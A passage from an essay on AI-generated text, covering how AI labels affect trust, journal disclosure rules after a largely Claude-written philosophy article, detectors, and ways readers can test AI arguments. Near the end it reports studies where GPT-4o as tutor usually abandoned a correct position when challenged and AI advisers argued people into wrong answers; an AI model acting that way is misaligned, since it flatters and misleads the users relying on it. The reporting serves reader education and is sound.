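These results are compatible with the small effects on judgements of texts. A student may think less of a lecturer who used AI to write feedback and still agree that the second paragraph of the essay contradicts the first, because the student can check the essay. Trust in the author matters much more when readers must take the author's word for something, as with a nurse's account of her own night shift.

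The penalty also gives writers a motive to keep quiet about using AI. But they lose even more trust if someone else exposes them, according to a summary from the University of Arizona, where Schilke and Reimann work.

### Labelled advice

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion, describes an experiment in which people learned that AI had written some advice. They thought its source was less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use or share it.

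The survey also covers a study of vaccine messages written by GPT-3. People disliked the messages more when the label named AI than when it named a human authority such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That comparison can't show whether readers distrusted AI or gave extra credit to a public health agency. Comparing an AI label with no label would have been fairer. In a third study, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. If an AI label put them off, they would miss out on advice they would otherwise have chosen, though a layperson's choice doesn't show that the model's advice was legally better.

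The effect of a label on moral advice is less clear. Americans preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to students' and GPT-4o's advice to a philosopher's, but the researchers hid the source, so the ratings show only how people respond without a label. The Japanese readers' reactions to letters are suggestive, but an apology and advice about apologising have different purposes. Someone who receives an apology wants to know that the sender means it, but a machine's lack of remorse doesn't make its advice on whether to apologise wrong, and the person asking mainly needs that advice to be right.

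### Can labels help readers spot what is false?

In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, participants saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each kind. The AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points on average, whether the headline was true or false and whether AI or a person had written it. The label therefore did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones.

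Without labels, people had rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the journalists' headlines for the same stories. The label therefore worked against a preference for AI-written headlines that readers didn't know they had. ChatGPT had based its headlines on the full articles, so this preference may have been justified.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) measured d′ itself, although it labelled images, not text. The researchers asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union whether the claims in social media posts were true. Each post had either a human-made or an AI-generated image, and either kind could accompany a true or a false claim. The researchers hoped labels would prompt people to think harder about every post, but d′ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a tiny difference that was barely significant.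 At those levels, a reader with no leaning towards "true" or "false" would be right about 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them.

People seem to have used the label as a shortcut. They rejected more of the false claims shown with AI-generated images, but also more of the true ones. They also believed more false claims shown with human-made images, perhaps because the lack of a label reassured them. Readers could make the same mistake with text by checking labelled articles carefully but reading a dishonest article by a person less carefully.

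Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, also compared accurate and inaccurate articles with and without labels. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Li and Yang found that the labels did not significantly affect how accurate or credible people thought the articles were.

None of these three experiments found evidence that labels improve discrimination, but their designs made an improvement unlikely. In the headline and image experiments, AI-generated material was true exactly as often as the rest, so the label carried no information about truth. It could only have helped by making people think harder, and people can't tell whether a headline about a distant event is true just by thinking harder. The experiments did not test arguments, where a reader who looks more closely can sometimes find a contradiction or a missing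 premise.

### Do labels make readers check?

People often say they read AI-generated text more critically and look for factual errors, according to *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), a study of how people edit scientific abstracts. What they do may differ from what they say, but at least one experiment has measured checking directly. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave 40 people in the Netherlands a series of short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. After each article, participants could spend a token to see the headline and publisher of the story it was based on. They believed their tokens were limited.

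Participants looked up the source of 31% of articles with no disclosure, 42% of those with a one-line disclosure and 46% of those with a detailed one. The detailed disclosure listed what AI had done and stated that a human editor had reviewed the article. It also reduced trust in lifestyle articles but not political ones. With the detailed disclosure, 28% of participants said they would subscribe to the outlet, compared with 50% with no disclosure.

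The disclosures may not have caused the increase in checking, because everyone read the articles without disclosures before those with them. People who think tokens are scarce may save them at the beginning and spend them towards the end. Eight participants said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Only four mentioned the use of AI as a reason, while 22 mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. The final analysis included only 34 people, because the other six had missed or ignored at least one disclosure, even though the researchers had told them to read it.

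Looking up a source is also only the start of checking. Participants saw a logo and a headline, not the original article, and Prajod and colleagues did not measure whether anyone caught more errors. A more direct test would be to plant errors in some texts, label a random half of all the texts, and count both the errors readers find and the correct passages they wrongly mark as errors. Academic reviewers would make good participants. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) notes that conferences already show reviewers statements about AI use, and asks whether anyone has tested if these statements help them judge the work.

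### Prejudice or reasonable caution?

Readers' comments in the Japanese study offer some evidence that labels create prejudice. Many readers complained that the writing was mechanical or unnatural after they were told that AI was involved. These complaints may have been fair, since GPT-4o had written it and the announcement may have drawn attention to faults they had overlooked. The comments from readers who were told that AI had contributed 0% are clearer evidence. One reader of a report written by GPT-4o praised its author as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere" because no AI was involved.

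On the opposing view, readers who know nothing else about a text are right to trust it less if AI-generated texts are usually worse. Whether this distrust helps them depends on which texts they meet. Suppose that only 10 in every 100 AI-generated texts are sound. In the invented example, the unlabelled readers would judge 53 of the 100 correctly and the harsher readers 69. Harshness helps here because most of the texts deserve rejection. If 60 in every 100 are sound, the same harshness lowers the number of correct verdicts from 68 to 64. The more discerning readers judge 75 correctly in both cases, so they don't need to know how good AI-generated texts usually are.

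A drop of 0.16 on a five-point scale would be much too small if AI-generated texts were as bad as the first case assumes, and unjustified if they were as good as human texts. Ignoring the AI label on the policy messages did no harm because the researchers had already removed the factual errors, but readers couldn't have known this. They might have been just as easy to persuade with the errors left in.

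The experiments also measured attitudes that are changing. Researchers collected the responses about headlines in 2023 and those about basic income and policy messages in 2024, when many people had barely used a chatbot. Familiarity reduced the penalty in several of the studies, so today's readers may react less to the same label. A weaker reaction would be an improvement if AI-generated texts have become more reliable, but not if readers have stopped noticing the label.

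Labelling a headline as false can help readers more than labelling it as AI-generated. Altay and Gilardi also tested a "false" label, which lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points, more than three times as much as the AI label. They recommend it for false AI-generated content. It applies only to headlines that somebody has already checked, so it doesn't penalise true ones just because AI wrote them.

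## Can readers rely on disclosure?

An AI label can help readers only if someone adds it, and that is usually up to the author. Fire Ologist's argument depended on nobody lying about where a text came from. In the summer of 2026, an author and a leading philosophy journal both disclosed that a language model had written most of an article. Within weeks, the journal decided not to publish any more such articles.

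### An experiment in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*

The author was Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and the model was Anthropic's Claude. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a guest post on Daily Nous of 13 August 2026, Goldstein says he worked with Claude much as a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest.

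The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knew this when they published the article. It names Goldstein as its only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments at the end. In *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?*, an opinion piece on a Swedish philosophy site, Svensson (2026) adds that Goldstein included a report on how he had worked with Claude. Jason Brennan, the editor-in-chief, explained that Claude could not be a co-author because the publisher, Wiley, doesn't allow AI co-authors.

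The acknowledgments disclosed Claude's role, but readers could easily have missed it. Someone who saw the article in a bibliography, or stopped reading halfway through, would have assumed that Goldstein wrote it. Even a reader who reached the acknowledgments learned about Claude too late to decide which claims to check while reading.

*Philosophically speaking* (Linacre, 2026), a post on a publishing blog, reports that Brennan accepted it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure when AI helps on this scale. Brennan also said that the comments on Goldstein's post, which numbered more than 340 by late September, might inform the journal's policy. According to Svensson, some philosophers agreed with Goldstein that the goal is to discover truths and that they should use AI if it helps, while others were angry enough to talk of quitting their jobs and moving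 to the woods to write with pen and paper.

The journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content while the argument was still going on. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reported the new policy on 24 August, after Seth Lazar, an associate editor, had shared it online. The editors argue that journals spread new knowledge and also identify talented researchers and give them credentials. They say researchers have many other ways to share knowledge, but few ways to earn credentials.

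This reason applies whether or not AI-written papers are good. A hiring committee assessing a candidate's ability has an obvious interest in the ban. A reader assessing an argument gains less, because the ban excludes good AI-written papers along with bad ones. The ban also rules out what Goldstein did. A philosopher who now writes a paper in the same way must either publish it elsewhere or not disclose Claude's role, and only honest philosophers will choose to publish elsewhere.

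### What silence means

Most papers carry no statement about AI, and what readers can infer from this depends on the journal. *Ethics*, another leading journal, lets authors use text, images or ideas from AI if they disclose which tools they used and how. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) reproduces the rules. If a chatbot suggests an objection, the author should say so, and may also have to find the person who first raised it, since the chatbot may have got it from that person's work. AI tools can't be authors or co-authors, because they can't take moral and legal responsibility for what they assert, argue and cite, as authors must. The editors warn that, other things being equal, they may prefer papers whose ideas come from the author.

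The position on editing is less clear. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief of *Ethics*, suggested that authors disclose even the use of AI to edit their own prose. After the final policy appeared, he wrote in the comments that using ChatGPT for such editing is like using a thesaurus or a copy-editor, and isn't dishonest even if the author doesn't acknowledge it. But when Kenny Easwaran asked about diagrams he had made with code written by Claude, Portmore thought the policy called for a note.

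If a paper in *Ethics* has no AI statement, readers therefore can't rule out that a chatbot reworded many of its sentences. One commenter objected that rewording a sentence can change its meaning, even if only slightly.

The *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* has the strictest of these rules. Its *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their papers, and the journal may publicly retract a paper if this turns out to be false. If a paper in this journal discloses no AI use, AI should have had no part in the text, provided that the author told the truth.

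Journals may eventually agree on a common approach. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg, 2026) announced a conference to seek one at New York University in April 2027, with editors from *Mind*, *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and several other journals. Easwaran replied that he doubted whether such a large and varied profession could or should coordinate, and preferred that smaller communities try different responses. That might suit philosophers who disagree about AI, but readers would have to learn each journal's rules to know what a missing disclosure statement meant.

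### Someone to vouch for the text

Schwitzgebel wants philosophy journals to reject AI-written submissions, but other philosophers think journals should accept such papers as long as a person takes responsibility for them. In the draft paper *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that the main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy, whoever or whatever wrote it. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. They expect most people to agree that a journal should publish it.

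Bob might mislead a hiring committee if he is a terrible philosopher while awake. Eva and his co-authors think this is a problem for the committee, not for editors. Editors are supposed to ignore how a paper would affect its author's career, which is partly why authors submit papers anonymously.

The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* could accept all this about the main purpose of journals and still defend their ban. They argued that other outlets can spread knowledge, so a journal loses little by doing slightly less of that work to protect its credentials. But an AI-written paper on somebody's website lacks the evidence about evidence that comes with journal publication, so its readers would have less help in judging it.

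Eva and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model, in which at least one person must sponsor every AI-written paper. For example, two logicians might ask a model to survey a large literature in an original way. They would read the result, check the citations, and submit it openly as AI work if they thought it was excellent. The byline could name both the model and the sponsors.

To stop AI papers from swamping journals, Eva and his co-authors suggest several possible limits:

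- a journal reviews only a certain number of AI papers a year;
- each philosopher may sponsor only one a year;
- each AI paper needs at least three sponsors;
- anyone who sponsors an AI paper at a journal can't submit their own work there for a year.

The last rule would require a large sacrifice from sponsors, so a sponsor's name would be fairly strong evidence that they thought highly of the paper. But none of these rules limits how many drafts a sponsor may generate before choosing one, and a sponsor who picks the best-looking of 100 drafts is likely to overrate it.

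The bioethicist Udo Schuklenk wants journals to stop asking who or what wrote a paper. In BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he argues that they instead need a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they aren't. A person could sign this warranty whether they wrote every word or checked and approved a manuscript that AI mostly drafted.

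A guarantor would be a good remedy for invented references, because anyone can check whether a source exists. The remedy is weaker for bad reasoning. Philosophers often publish arguments that their colleagues find unconvincing without losing their jobs, so a guarantor would risk little by signing a paper with a subtle fallacy.

A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* emphasises quality instead. In "Strokovna revija", an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, he asks why a journal should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards. His own journal lets authors use a pseudonym if they fear for their careers or safety. If a pseudonymous author published an AI-written paper there, readers would not know whom to hold responsible.

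The table compares what each rule or proposal would let a reader infer.

| Rule or proposal | Can AI write most of the paper? | What must people disclose or promise? | What silence about AI leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, from August 2026 | No | That depends on where the editors draw the line between help and authorship | Smaller amounts of AI help |
| *Ethics* | Not as an author, and the editors prefer the author's own ideas | Which tools they used for text, images or ideas, and how | AI editing of the author's prose |
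| *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal* | No | That AI contributed nothing to content, style or citations | Only dishonesty or mistakes |
| Sponsorship Model | Yes | That the paper is AI work, and who vouches for it | Dishonesty, and AI help too small to count |
| Guarantor | Yes | Who answers for the claims and sources | Everything about how the text came to exist |

### Why authors keep quiet

All of these rules except the guarantor's depend on authors admitting what they did, and few seem to. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu found that about 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had a policy on AI, usually one that required disclosure. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or about one in a thousand, explicitly disclosed using AI.

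It is hard to believe that only one author in a thousand had anything to disclose, since AI use rose about as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Still, many of the papers without a disclosure may have involved no AI, and some authors may have used it only for corrections that their journal didn't ask them to report.

Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that journals increasingly require authors to disclose AI assistance, but that authors who do so damage their reputations, especially if the assistance was substantial. Authors therefore have the strongest motive to conceal AI assistance when readers most need to know about it. Loi doesn't think existing journals can solve this by adjusting their policies, because the competition for prestige rewards concealment.

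People lose trust when they admit to using AI, which supports his argument, even though they lose more if someone else exposes them. Suppose an author loses 10 units of reputation by admitting it and 40 by being exposed (the numbers are invented). An author who cares only about reputation will keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 25%. An author who discloses out of honesty loses the 10 units and gets nothing in return.

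Writers may also sincerely believe that they have nothing to disclose. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to imagine reading or writing various texts and say whether the writer needed to disclose using AI. Those who imagined reading the texts thought disclosure necessary more often than those who imagined writing them. Both groups thought it more necessary if the writer could not have produced the text without AI, or had put a lot of AI-generated wording directly into it.

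Readers were more likely to think disclosure necessary when the writer had let AI take the lead, but writers were less likely to. If real writers feel the same way, those who control a text least will also feel least obliged to disclose their use of AI.

Neither the effort that went into the writing nor the purpose of the text (to help readers evaluate the writer, to teach them or to entertain them) made a significant difference. The situations were imaginary, and people may be more forgiving of themselves when they have a real paper to publish. Fang and colleagues also describe an earlier finding, the "AI ghostwriter effect", that people are less likely to credit AI for contributing to a text than to credit a human for the same contribution.

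If many authors don't disclose their use of AI, readers can infer very little from a missing statement. Suppose that AI mostly wrote 20 of 100 papers, and that five of those 20 include a statement disclosing it. Of the 95 papers without a statement, 15 are mostly AI-written, so finding no statement lowers the chance only from 20% to 16%. If 19 of the 20 had included a statement, the chance would fall to about 1%.

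### Working out the origin without the author

Some readers can recognise AI-generated text without being told. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to classify 300 non-fiction articles as human-written or AI-generated. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. They noticed words that models overuse, as well as qualities such as formality and a lack of originality. People who rarely used language models did little better than chance.

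Each article was written by either a person or a model, which makes the task easier than it often is outside an experiment. In E-International Relations' *Reflections on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, the editor-in-chief of a politics website recalls that in 2023 its editors began to spot and reject obvious AI text quickly. Later submissions often mixed human and AI writing. Some were human drafts that a chatbot had reworked, and the editors often couldn't tell how much of the substance was the author's. They sometimes published such a piece because it contained a worthwhile insight and they couldn't prove that the author had broken the rules.

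Detection software has improved, but people disagree about whether to trust it. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (July 2026) advised referees not to put a suspicious paper into a detector, because this might breach confidentiality and because detectors' accuracy seemed doubtful. It recommended instead sending the editor a few suspicious passages with an explanation.

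By November, Daily Nous had published *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), in which Maximilian Noichl uses a detector to estimate that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. His sample of 11,957 published papers seems to cover several years. He chose MELD, an open-source detector that he could run on a machine he controlled, which made confidentiality less of a problem. Pangram, a commercial detector that he suspects is somewhat better, would have cost about $5 a paper.

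MELD represents each piece of text as a list of numbers that reflects its context. During training on texts of known origin, it learns reference points for human writing and for several families of AI models. It scores a new text by how close its pieces are to those reference points, and the user chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-generated. Noichl chose the score that only 1% of a set of papers from 2021 and 2022 exceeded. Almost all of those papers appeared before ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

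MELD's developers report that, at that threshold, it catches 99.7% of AI texts in their own tests. If it did as well on philosophy papers and flagged 12% of them, AI would have contributed to about 11% of the papers, and about 7% of the flagged papers would be false alarms. But Noichl warns that new models may be harder to detect for a time. If MELD still flagged 12% but caught only 70% of the papers involving AI, AI would have contributed to about 16% of all the papers, and to about 5% of those that MELD passed as human.

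A false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a survey may be unacceptable when an editor is judging one author. If a journal receives 500 human-written papers a year, a detector with Noichl's threshold would wrongly flag about five of them. Pangram's developers report a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean one wrongly flagged paper in 20 years.

This difference also matters when AI use is rare. According to Leiter Reports (2026), Julian Nyarko ran Pangram on 273 articles that leading law reviews published in 2025 and found some sign of AI in nine, or 3.3%. With a 1% false-alarm rate, nearly three of those nine could have been mistakes. Noichl's 12% is for a later year and comes from a different detector, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that philosophers use AI more than lawyers do.

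Readers mostly want to know who did the thinking, and even a perfect detector of this kind could not reliably establish that from the wording. Noichl counted any text that had passed through a model, and it is still hard to separate editing and translation from full generation. A detector might flag a paper that a philosopher wrote in Portuguese and had a chatbot translate, but miss one whose author took the entire argument from a chatbot and put it into her own words.

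Language models may be able to identify who or what wrote a text. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a preprint in which researchers gave models a single text, with no web access or list of suspects, and asked who wrote it. The researchers claim that the best models can tell whether the writer was a person or an AI, which company's AI it was, and often which person. Claude Fable 5.2, which did best, correctly identified who wrote 56% of the confidential peer reviews and which accounts posted 31% of the recent Reddit comments. People were easier to identify if their writing was in the training data or they had published a lot online.

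If these results hold up, authors will find it harder to hide AI's part in a paper, so they will have more reason to disclose it. But reviewers who criticise a powerful colleague will also find it harder to stay anonymous. And a model that identifies the right person more than half the time can still be wrong, so its answer alone would be a poor basis for an accusation.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses an AI system professionally to generate or alter text must disclose this if the text is published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest".

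The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. For example, a website that automatically publishes AI-written news must tell its readers, but a newspaper whose editor reviews and takes responsibility for an AI-written article doesn't have to. Some uses in law enforcement are also exempt.

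In effect, the law accepts responsibility as a substitute for disclosure, much as Schuklenk does. If publishers obey it, a reader who finds no label on a news article can conclude that a person wrote or reviewed it, but can't tell which. Article 50(4) also doesn't specify how careful the review must be, so an editor might check every figure against its source or just skim the article for two minutes.

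Goldstein's article would probably fall under the exception even if it counted as informing the public, because he reviewed the drafts and the journal took editorial responsibility. Article 50(4) doesn't cover a chatbot's private advice about a quarrel or an illness, since nobody publishes it, but the person asking usually knows that the advice comes from AI.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

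"AI was used in preparing this article" could mean that AI corrected a comma, or that it wrote the whole article and nobody read it before publication. A useful statement would include enough detail for readers to decide how far to trust the text and what to check.

Suppose the essay about nurses' night shifts opened with a more detailed note. The author might explain that they chose the conclusion and wrote a one-page outline, then name the model that proposed the main argument and drafted every section in May 2026. They might add that they picked the clearest of 12 drafts, opened all 31 sources and compared each figure with the original, but did not assess the studies' methods. They might also explain that the story about the fourth night came from an interview with a nurse, and end by naming a person who will answer for errors.

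A reader could use each of these details. The 12 drafts are a reason to expect that the chosen one looks better than it is. A reader with only ten minutes to check the essay would do better to check the studies' methods than the figures. The interview means that the nurse's story is somebody's testimony, although the reader still has to trust the author's account of it. If researchers later find that the model often misreports a certain kind of study, readers will know that the essay may be affected.

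Authors could lie in a detailed note as easily as in a short one, but the lie would be easier to catch. A reader could disprove the claim that the author opened all 31 sources by finding one that doesn't exist. A statement that a human reviewed the text is much harder to disprove, because even a glance might count as a review.

The note belongs at the beginning, so that readers see it before they start to form an opinion. A longer account can go in a report like Goldstein's on his work with Claude or the methodology reports in the AI Philosophy Competition. Authors shouldn't have to disclose that AI corrected their spelling, because readers will soon learn to skip the notes if every article opens with trivial details. The answers that Fang and colleagues collected suggest that disclosure should start with texts that the author could not have written without AI or that contain a lot of its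 wording.

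## How can a reader test an AI-generated text?

A good disclosure note helps readers decide what to check, but they still have to check it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to live with a past mistake, and it answers: "A wise person accepts what cannot be changed. The past cannot be changed. So a wise person does not dwell on regret." The advice sounds sensible, and many people would accept it without checking it. A reader who plans to act on it or share it can test it step by step.

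### Form a view before reading

Before reading an AI's answer, the reader can write down their own view, their main reason for it and how sure they are. Someone asking about regret might write, "It depends on whether I can still do anything about it." If the answer changes their mind, they can look for the sentence that changed it and check whether it contains a reason.

There is little evidence for this step. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people are less likely to rely too heavily on AI advice if they have to decide for themselves before seeing it. But deciding first offers limited protection. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true before and after talking to an AI adviser. In 140 sessions, the person was right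 at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. In about half of those sessions, the person ended up wrong.

A first view can also make readers too lenient towards arguments that support it. In another 90 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer the person had started with, and 81% ended with that answer. Readers should therefore also write down what would change their minds.

### Restate the argument

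The next step is to rewrite the text as premises and a conclusion, in plain words. The passage about regret is already short, so it needs little rewriting:

1. A wise person accepts what cannot be changed.
2. The past cannot be changed.
3. Therefore, a wise person does not dwell on regret.

The two premises support only the conclusion that a wise person accepts the past. Neither mentions regret, so the stated conclusion needs another premise, that anyone who accepts the past does not dwell on regret.

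The belief-bias experiments give this step some support, because students who worked from the premises to the conclusion were less likely to accept an invalid argument.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant that connects the two. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies his scheme to an argument whose claim is that a politician is unfit for office and whose grounds are that his friend was involved in scandals. The unstated warrant is that a friend's scandals show the politician to be incompetent, which few people would accept once they saw it written down. Writers often leave out a warrant because it is obvious, but leaving it out can also hide the weakest part of an argument.

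### Look for words that change their meaning

Once the reader adds the missing premise, the word "accepts" appears in two premises, and the argument works only if it means the same thing in both.

"Accept" can mean "acknowledge as a fact". In that sense, the first premise is plausible, because a wise person doesn't deny that he crashed the car. But the missing premise is false, because people can regret a cruel remark only if they acknowledge that they made it.

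Accepting something can also mean no longer caring about it. The missing premise is then true, since nobody dwells on what they no longer care about, but the first premise becomes hard to believe. Parents can't bring back a child who has died, and it would be absurd to call them unwise for still caring.

The passage is persuasive because a reader can agree with the first premise in one sense of a word and draw the conclusion in the other. Logicians call this equivocation. A reader can detect it by replacing the suspect word everywhere with the same longer phrase, such as "acknowledges as a fact".

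A defender of the passage might suggest a third meaning, that accepting something means ceasing to wish it had not happened. The conclusion is then almost a truism if "dwell" means to brood without purpose, but doubtful if it means to think about something for a long time, because a person who has done serious harm may need a long time to understand it. The repaired argument might be sound, but only with a much weaker conclusion than the original seemed to have.

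### Check facts and sources

The passage contains no facts to look up, but a longer version might cite a study to claim that people who let go of regret live longer. The reader should find the study and check that it measured both regret and lifespan, and that its results support the claim. In a long text, it makes sense to start with the claims the conclusion depends on.

Jain and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested what kind of help people need to check facts. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini and built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people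 was right 71.3% of the time.

The researchers then showed each group different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong (61.5% without help, 64.0% with it). When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy reached 86% if the verdict was right, but was significantly lower than that of people without help if it was wrong. A reader who asks a chatbot to check a claim should therefore read the source before the chatbot's opinion of it.

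Practice also improved accuracy. In a later round, people working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. By then, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the fullest version of the output, which included a verdict and a confidence score, lowered it.

Looking things up can also make readers too confident. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers by GPT-4 and let them do research online. People became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Readers may reduce this risk by searching for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

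### Look for the strongest counterexample

When a text reaches a general conclusion, the reader can look for a case that doesn't fit. For example, a text might conclude that wise people don't dwell on what they can't change. The reader could imagine a man, Martin, who let a colleague take the blame for his mistake last month, and she lost her bonus. He can't change what he did, but if he stops thinking about it, he will probably never tell their manager the truth. A wise person in his position would dwell on his regret at least until he had confessed and apologised.

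Some counterexamples require only a small correction. A novelist who dwells on her regrets to find material for a book is also an exception, but the chatbot could allow for her by adding the word "usually". Martin's case, however, reveals a mistake in the reasoning. Although people can't change the past, they can often change its effects, and regret is one of the things that makes them try.

Recchia and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people are less prone to confirmation bias if they deliberately consider alternatives. In their own experiment, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before questioning a chatbot. These participants were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Considering both sides also has limits, since it didn't stop philosophers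 from being influenced by the order of the trolley cases.

### Ask what is new and whom the advice would harm

Comparing the text with the notes from the first step helps the reader judge its value. If it adds nothing to them, the reader has learned little, though the text may still be a useful reminder. To check whether an idea is new to other people, the reader can search for it in several wordings. Even if the search finds nothing, the idea may be old, because an earlier author may have used other terms. This example needs no search, because people have used the proverb about not crying over spilt milk to make the same point for centuries.

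A reader can judge whether advice is wise by imagining different people following it. Ruth is 70 and still lies awake because she was abroad when her mother died 30 years ago. She has nobody to apologise to and has learned all she can from what happened. The passage might do her good, even though its argument is fallacious. If Martin follows the same advice, his colleague will go on suffering for his mistake.

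Martin may also like the passage more than Ruth does, because it excuses him from an awkward conversation. Anyone who feels relieved by advice should ask who else it affects. The chatbot could have told Ruth and Martin apart by asking whether they could still put anything right. Even without asking, it could have written: "If you can still put something right, do that first. If you can't, going over it again will not help anyone." This version is no more original than the first, but Martin could no longer use it as an excuse.

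### Questioning the author

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words are like the figures in a painting, which look alive but can't answer questions. He adds that every reader gets the same words, whether or not they suit that reader, and that a text needs its author to defend it against unfair criticism.

Part of this complaint doesn't apply to chatbots. Martin can ask what "accepts" means, describe what he did and get advice that fits his situation. But while a human author can often remember what she meant by a sentence, a language model generates a new explanation to fit the conversation and may have no earlier intention to report. It could write a fluent defence of either meaning of "accepts", so Martin would have to test that defence as well.

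A model may also give up a good argument when somebody objects. Shi and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated conversations in which GPT-4o, with simple instructions to act as a tutor, tried to convince a student that a text contained a fallacy. GPT-4o also played the student, who defended the text. A different model judged that the tutor kept its position in only 8.7% of the conversations. So if a chatbot withdraws its advice when Martin objects, he can't conclude that his objection was good.

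Recchia and colleagues measured how much people gain from questioning a model. They gave 192 participants four questions each, about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and an early OpenAI model had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after questioning the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted its original answers.

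Of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong, people answered 72 correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, they had drawn out a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. Readers can look for contradictions by opening two new conversations and asking about the same point from opposite directions. Martin might ask in one whether accepting the past means no longer caring about it, and in the other whether someone who has accepted the past should still apologise. If the answer to both is yes, the two answers are hard to reconcile. Such questions mainly test soundness, but questions about the reader's own circumstances can make advice wiser.

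### Learning to spot fallacies

A reader who has learned about equivocation is more likely to think to check whether "accepts" changes its meaning. But teaching people logic doesn't always improve their reasoning. The 40 hours of lectures, for example, made no difference to undergraduates. Shi and colleagues tried a more active method, an AI tutor called LFTutor that teaches by Socratic questioning.

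LFTutor uses Toulmin's scheme to find the weak part of each student reply. If the student gives no evidence, it prompts for some. If the evidence doesn't clearly support the claim, it challenges the assumption that connects them. It offers a full refutation only when the student has given a complete argument. It also keeps a list of points already in dispute, so a student can't win by repeating one. Another model checks each of LFTutor's replies before the student sees it.

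Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and a plain chatbot about texts from American presidential debates that they had initially judged logical. They rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.35 for the chatbot, and scored it significantly higher on eight of the nine measures. But these ratings measure people's opinions of the tutor, not whether they became better at finding fallacies in new texts. A stronger experiment would test them on unfamiliar passages a month later and include some sound arguments, because people who have just learned the names of fallacies may see them where there are none.

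Learning to recognise fallacies helps readers judge a text's reasoning, but they may still believe an invented statistic. This training also doesn't help them judge whether the text is valuable or wise.

### AI critics and debates

Readers can also ask one AI system to criticise another's text. In a research method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time by design.

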